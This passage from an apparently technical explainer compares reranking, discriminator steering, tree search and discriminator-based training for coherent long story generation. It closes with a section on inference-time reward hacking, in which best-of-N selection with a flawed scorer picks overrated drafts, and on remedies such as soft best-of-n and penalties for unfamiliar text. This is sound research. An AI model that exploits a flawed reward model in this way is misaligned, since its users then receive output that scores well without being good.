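| Flawed judge, first accepted candidate kept | (0.27 / 0.41)¹² | 0.7% |

The second and third procedures produce the same amount of text, but choosing after each passage works far better because the system can combine good passages that would otherwise be scattered across different drafts.

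In the last row, the judge accepts 90% of good passages and 20% of bad ones. Of all candidates, 27% are good and accepted (0.3 × 0.9) and 14% are bad and accepted (0.7 × 0.2). An accepted passage is therefore good 66% of the time, and 12 in a row are good only 0.7% of the time, which is still about 12,500 times as often as in a single draft.

The chance of success is low mainly because the judge accepts some bad passages, which then stay in the story. Rejecting a good passage only means generating another draft. If the judge accepted every good passage but still accepted 20% of the bad ones, the chance of success would rise only to 1%. If it kept accepting 90% of the good ones but accepted only 5% of the bad ones, the chance would be 23%.

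Steering would change each candidate's chance of being coherent. If it doubled that chance from 0.3 to 0.6, the original flawed judge would select a coherent story 19% of the time. This is a reason to combine steering with reranking, as DOC does.

The calculation assumes that passages are independent, that the judge's errors on different candidates are independent, and that the system keeps drawing until the judge accepts a candidate. The 0.3 and the judge's error rates are invented. In a real story, a bad passage can spoil the ones after it, and a judge that misses a particular kind of mistake may miss it in every candidate. A passage can also seem coherent by itself but contradict the first chapter. However, some premises are easier for a model than others, so whole drafts probably succeed more often than they would if passages were independent.

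### Access and cost

Reranking needs only the base model's text, FUDGE and DOC need its next-token probabilities, and PPLM also needs access to its internals.

The table compares the compute that reranking and steering need for a story of 3,072 tokens, or 12 passages of 256 tokens as in Re3. A base-model step is one calculation of next-token probabilities.

| Method | Base-model steps | Texts or prefixes scored |
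|---|---|---|
| One draft, no discriminator | 3,072 | 0 |
| Best of 10 whole drafts | 30,720 | 10 |
| Best of 10 for each passage | 30,720 | 120 |
| RankGen's beam search, every 20 tokens | about 61,000 | about 3,100 |
| Steering with 200 candidate tokens | 3,072 | 614,400 |
| Tree search, 50 rounds per token | 153,600 | 153,600 |
| Resampling 10,000 drafts of every 40 tokens | about 31 million | about 770,000 |

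These counts follow from each method's settings and do not translate directly into time. Scoring usually takes much less compute than a base-model step if the discriminator is small, as DOC's was, especially if it reads from left to right. Reranking can generate all the drafts of a passage at once, whereas steering has to wait for the scores before writing each token. As a rough guide, reranking takes less compute than steering when the base model is small and the judge needs a lot of compute, while steering takes less when the base model is large and the discriminator is small.

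### Early or late

A discriminator can judge a finished text more reliably than a partial one, but by then it can no longer influence how the text develops. In *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained a discriminator on every prefix of human-written and machine-written news summaries. It was right 65% of the time after one token and 98% after 140.

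Their system applies the discriminator at every step of a beam search:

f(x, y) = log P(y | x) + α log D(x, y)

D is the estimated probability that a person wrote the summary so far, and α is the control strength. To save time, the discriminator scores only the base model's ten most likely candidates. With α at 1, the summaries scored 28.4 on BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries, compared with 27.7 for ordinary beam search. With α at 5, the score fell to 24.3, although the summaries were much less repetitive. Scialom and colleagues think the strong setting pushed the text so far from the base model's usual output that the model could no longer produce good continuations.

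*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) compared using the discriminator at different stages of generation. The base model was a version of T5-small that either wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs or summarised news. The table shows the percentage of outputs that two discriminators classified as human-written. The guiding discriminator also helped choose the text in every row except the first, while the separate discriminator was used only for evaluation.

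| When the discriminator acts | Questions, guiding | Questions, separate | Summaries, guiding | Summaries, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| On complete texts | 20.2% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| At every step of a beam search | 28.1% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| During a tree search | 33.5% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 11.8% |

Using the discriminator at every step worked better than using it only on complete texts, even though its early scores were less reliable, and tree search did best. But the differences were much smaller when a separate discriminator scored the results. For questions, tree search gained 18 points on the guiding discriminator's scores and under 6 on the separate one's. The separate discriminator was stricter because its training included outputs from all the methods, but part of the gap probably comes from text that scored well on the guiding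 discriminator without being more like human writing.

### Tree search

Ordinary beam search can reach a point where the discriminator gives every surviving candidate a low score. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes this as a limitation of all strictly left-to-right decoding. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, explores several possible continuations before choosing the next token.

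Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022), in *PPL-MCTS*, applied it to controlling the sentiment and emotion of short texts. Their system repeats four steps, usually 50 times, before it writes each token:

1. It follows a path through the continuations explored so far until it reaches an unexplored point.
2. The base model proposes possible next tokens there.
3. The base model may write some way ahead, which is called a roll-out.
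4. The discriminator scores the result, and the system uses this score to update the average for every token along the path.

On the way down the tree, the system picks the token with the highest value of

average score + c × P(token | prefix) × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of rounds that have passed through this prefix, n is the number that have tried this token, and c is a constant. The first term favours tokens that have led to good text. The second favours tokens that the base model finds likely and the search has rarely tried. After the last round, the system writes the token that the search visited most often.

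In the ferrywoman's story, the search might begin with "Ilse dived", the most likely continuation. If the discriminator detected that this contradicts her inability to swim, it would give low scores to continuations that begin this way, and later rounds of the search would move to "Ilse tugged". The search makes better use of the discriminator's scores but does not make them more accurate.

Chaffin and colleagues compared tree search with reranking and two steering methods, PPLM and GeDi. GeDi steers with a small generative discriminator. The table shows their results for product reviews in French. Overlap measures how much a method's texts share phrases with one another, so lower numbers mean more variety. Three people rated the readability of texts from the four methods that have a number in the last column.

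| Method | Right sentiment | Overlap | Perplexity | Readability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking beam search outputs | 64% | 0.82 | 3.3 | – |
| Reranking 50 random samples | 92% | 0.12 | 14.3 | 2.83 |
| PPLM | 79% | 0.23 | 8.3 | 3.12 |
| GeDi | 94% | 0.40 | 8.0 | 4.19 |
| Tree search without roll-outs | 89% | 0.54 | 5.0 | 4.05 |

Reranking controlled sentiment well only when the candidates were varied. Beam search produced reviews too similar for reranking to make much difference, a problem Holtzman and colleagues had noticed in 2018. Random sampling produced more varied reviews, but the chosen ones were the hardest to read, so some of the variety was bad writing. The researchers ranked the samples by sentiment alone and reported the temperature that gave the best sentiment accuracy. Adding a fluency score or lowering the temperature might have made the chosen reviews much more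 readable.

Looking ahead with ten-token roll-outs raised tree search's accuracy from 89% to 95%, and five tokens were enough to match GeDi. Longer roll-outs added little, but it is much easier to judge a review's sentiment from a few extra tokens than to judge whether a plot will make sense.

The most relevant human ratings come from *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, in which three professional English speakers rated 300 summaries from 1 to 5. Compared with beam search, tree search raised coherence (structure and organisation) from 3.1 to 3.5 but lowered consistency (the proportion of facts that agreed with the source article) from 3.9 to 3.4. Both changes were statistically significant. The discriminator had learned to recognise summaries that looked human, and a well-organised summary can still contain false statements. Similarly, a story system could produce smoother passages that contradict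 earlier ones more often.

None of these tests used long stories. The evidence on long stories comes from removing parts of Re3 and DOC, where reranking improved coherence and steering mainly improved relevance. The two systems used different base models and judges, so the results do not show which method is stronger. In PPLM's earlier tests, reranking matched steering for sentiment but not for topics, which suggests that the stronger method depends on how often the base model produces the desired quality unaided.

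### Training on the discriminator's score

A third option is to use the discriminator during training and then generate text normally. This changes the base model, so it is not a decoding method, but it uses the same kind of score. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (2018), Cho, Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to write the next five sentences of a hotel or restaurant review.

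The researchers used two discriminators. The coherence discriminator compares the first five sentences of a review with the next five, and the cohesion discriminator compares each pair of neighbouring sentences. For negative examples, they took continuations from other reviews, shuffled the real ones, or did both, shuffling whole sentences for coherence and the words within a sentence for cohesion. When the real continuation of a hotel review was mixed with 100 wrong ones, the better coherence discriminator ranked it first 26% of the time.

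The network then wrote its own continuations and received a reward for each:

R = D(x, y_gen) − average of D(x, y_neg)

A continuation's reward is its score minus the average score of the negative examples, so it is positive only when the continuation scores above that average. Training makes continuations with high rewards more likely, and the researchers gave coherence and cohesion equal weight. They also continued ordinary training on human reviews to keep the network from producing ungrammatical text that scored well.

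Judges compared the trained network's continuations of 200 hotel reviews with those the same network wrote before this training. They found the new continuation more coherent in 37% of judgements and the old one in 32%, with the rest neutral. The results for cohesion were almost the same, 36% to 31%. The improvements are small, but the variety of phrases barely changed and the trained network needed only one draft. Judges still preferred human continuations to the network's for coherence, 40% to 29%. That comparison is less reliable because Cho and colleagues excluded judges who chose the machine's text over the human's more than 40% of the time.

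Guided decoding can also be combined with training. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* trained its base model on the output of its own discriminator-guided tree search, and retrained the discriminator as the model improved. With ordinary beam search, the trained model scored 3.5 for coherence, as high as the original model with tree search, and 4.0 for consistency, so it avoided the loss of accuracy. Using tree search with the trained model raised coherence to 3.9, while consistency was 3.9. The main disadvantage was training time, which rose from 2 hours to 26 for summaries. A system that writes many texts could make up this time, since each text would need only a single draft.

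*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru, 2023) combines reranking and steering in another way. A common form of reinforcement learning trains a second model, called a value model, to predict the final reward from unfinished text. Developers normally discard it after training, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to guide a tree search. On four text generation tasks, this produced text much preferable to what the trained model produced alone. The value model suits steering well because it has already learned to judge unfinished text written by the same base model.

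### When more drafts make the result worse

If the scorer is flawed, generating more drafts eventually leads the system to choose drafts because the scorer overrates them. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. With a perfect scorer, more drafts could only help.

There is an exact limit on how far best-of-N can move from the base model. Imagine ranking all the drafts that the base model might write by score, and let u be a draft's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draft, every position is equally likely. For the best of N drafts, the probability density of u is N × uᴺ⁻¹, so high positions become more likely as N grows. The KL divergence between the two is

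∫ N uᴺ⁻¹ log( N uᴺ⁻¹ ) du = log N − (N − 1) / N

with the integral running from 0 to 1. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence for a language model never exceeds this value. It can be lower, for example when the model often writes the same text twice.

The limit grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 1.4 for 10 drafts to 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Choosing passage by passage moves much further from the base model because the divergences add up. Twelve choices, each among ten candidates, allow a total of 16.8, which would take about 55 million whole drafts to reach. The same paper reports that choosing block by block generally gives a similar balance between score and divergence with a tenth as many candidates.

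A small divergence does not guarantee a good result. Suppose that a draft's true quality equals its position u, except that the top 5% are worthless and only look good to the scorer. The chance that none of N drafts falls in this group is 0.95ᴺ, and the expected quality of the chosen draft is

N / (N + 1) × 0.95ᴺ⁺¹

This is 0.45 for one draft, 0.62 for four, 0.52 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. More drafts help at first because the scorer is right about most of them. After that, additional drafts mainly turn up more of the ones it gets wrong.

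Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They proved that, as N grows, the expected true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once, so it can rise and then fall. A flawed scorer does not always cause a decline, but a sufficiently bad one makes even the first extra draft harmful.

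The researchers used a small language model, Pythia 1.4B, and treated an established reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong, and used these to choose among up to 12,600 responses per prompt. In several runs, true quality rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

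Khalaf and colleagues tested three ways of selecting less aggressively:

- **Fewer drafts.** The system stops at the N where true quality peaks.
- **Soft best-of-n.** The system draws one of the n drafts at random, as in residual energy-based models, with each score multiplied by an adjustable control strength. At a strength of zero, every draft is equally likely.
- **Best-of-Poisson.** The system draws the number of drafts at random from a Poisson distribution and adds one, then keeps the best. In theory this comes very close to the best possible balance between score and divergence, with only one setting to adjust.

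All three methods avoided the decline when the researchers set their parameters correctly. In a test where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards. Best-of-Poisson does not prevent the decline by itself, because true quality still falls if the average number of drafts is too high.

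Finding the right setting requires true scores for a sample of texts. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses these scores to locate the turning point, and they suggest getting them from a stronger but more expensive model. Human ratings are the obvious alternative for story coherence, but they would have to be far more reliable than those in HANNA, where workers disagreed widely.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried to correct the scores instead. Reward models are least reliable on unusual responses, which a large number of drafts is more likely to include. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. When a response is unlike those in training, the prediction is poor, and the system subtracts a penalty:

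corrected score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of problems with known answers, but the small network was trained only on the first set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of drafts and at 512 drafts.

| Selection by | School maths, best | School maths, 512 | Harder maths, best | Harder maths, 512 | Mixed reasoning, best | Mixed reasoning, 512 |
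|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school maths and slightly improved the best result. On the other two sets, the system worked best without the reward model. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a poor reward model but does not make its scores useful.

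Among 1,000 answers to one problem, a wrong answer had the highest reward because it was long and looked carefully reasoned. The penalty moved it to 996th place, probably because it did not follow the required format. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

Yu and colleagues also assess earlier remedies. Better reward models help, but developers cannot anticipate every flaw that a large search might exploit. A 2025 method by Huang and colleagues keeps the selected responses statistically close to the base model's. It prevents quality from falling as drafts are added, but rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block worked on both methods, so this criticism comes partly from one of the 2025 method's own developers.

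Another remedy is to retrain the discriminator on the texts it helped select, so that it learns to reject what it overrated. In summarisation experiments by Scialom and colleagues, this raised the BLEU-1 score from 24.3 to 27.5 at the excessive control strength, almost as high as without a discriminator, and from 28.4 to 29.3 at the moderate strength.

These experiments covered mathematics, reasoning, instructions and news, where a typical response is often a good one. A penalty on unfamiliar text could be more harmful in fiction. It might reject incoherent drafts that the scorer had rated too highly, but it might also pass over an original story in favour of a clichéd one.
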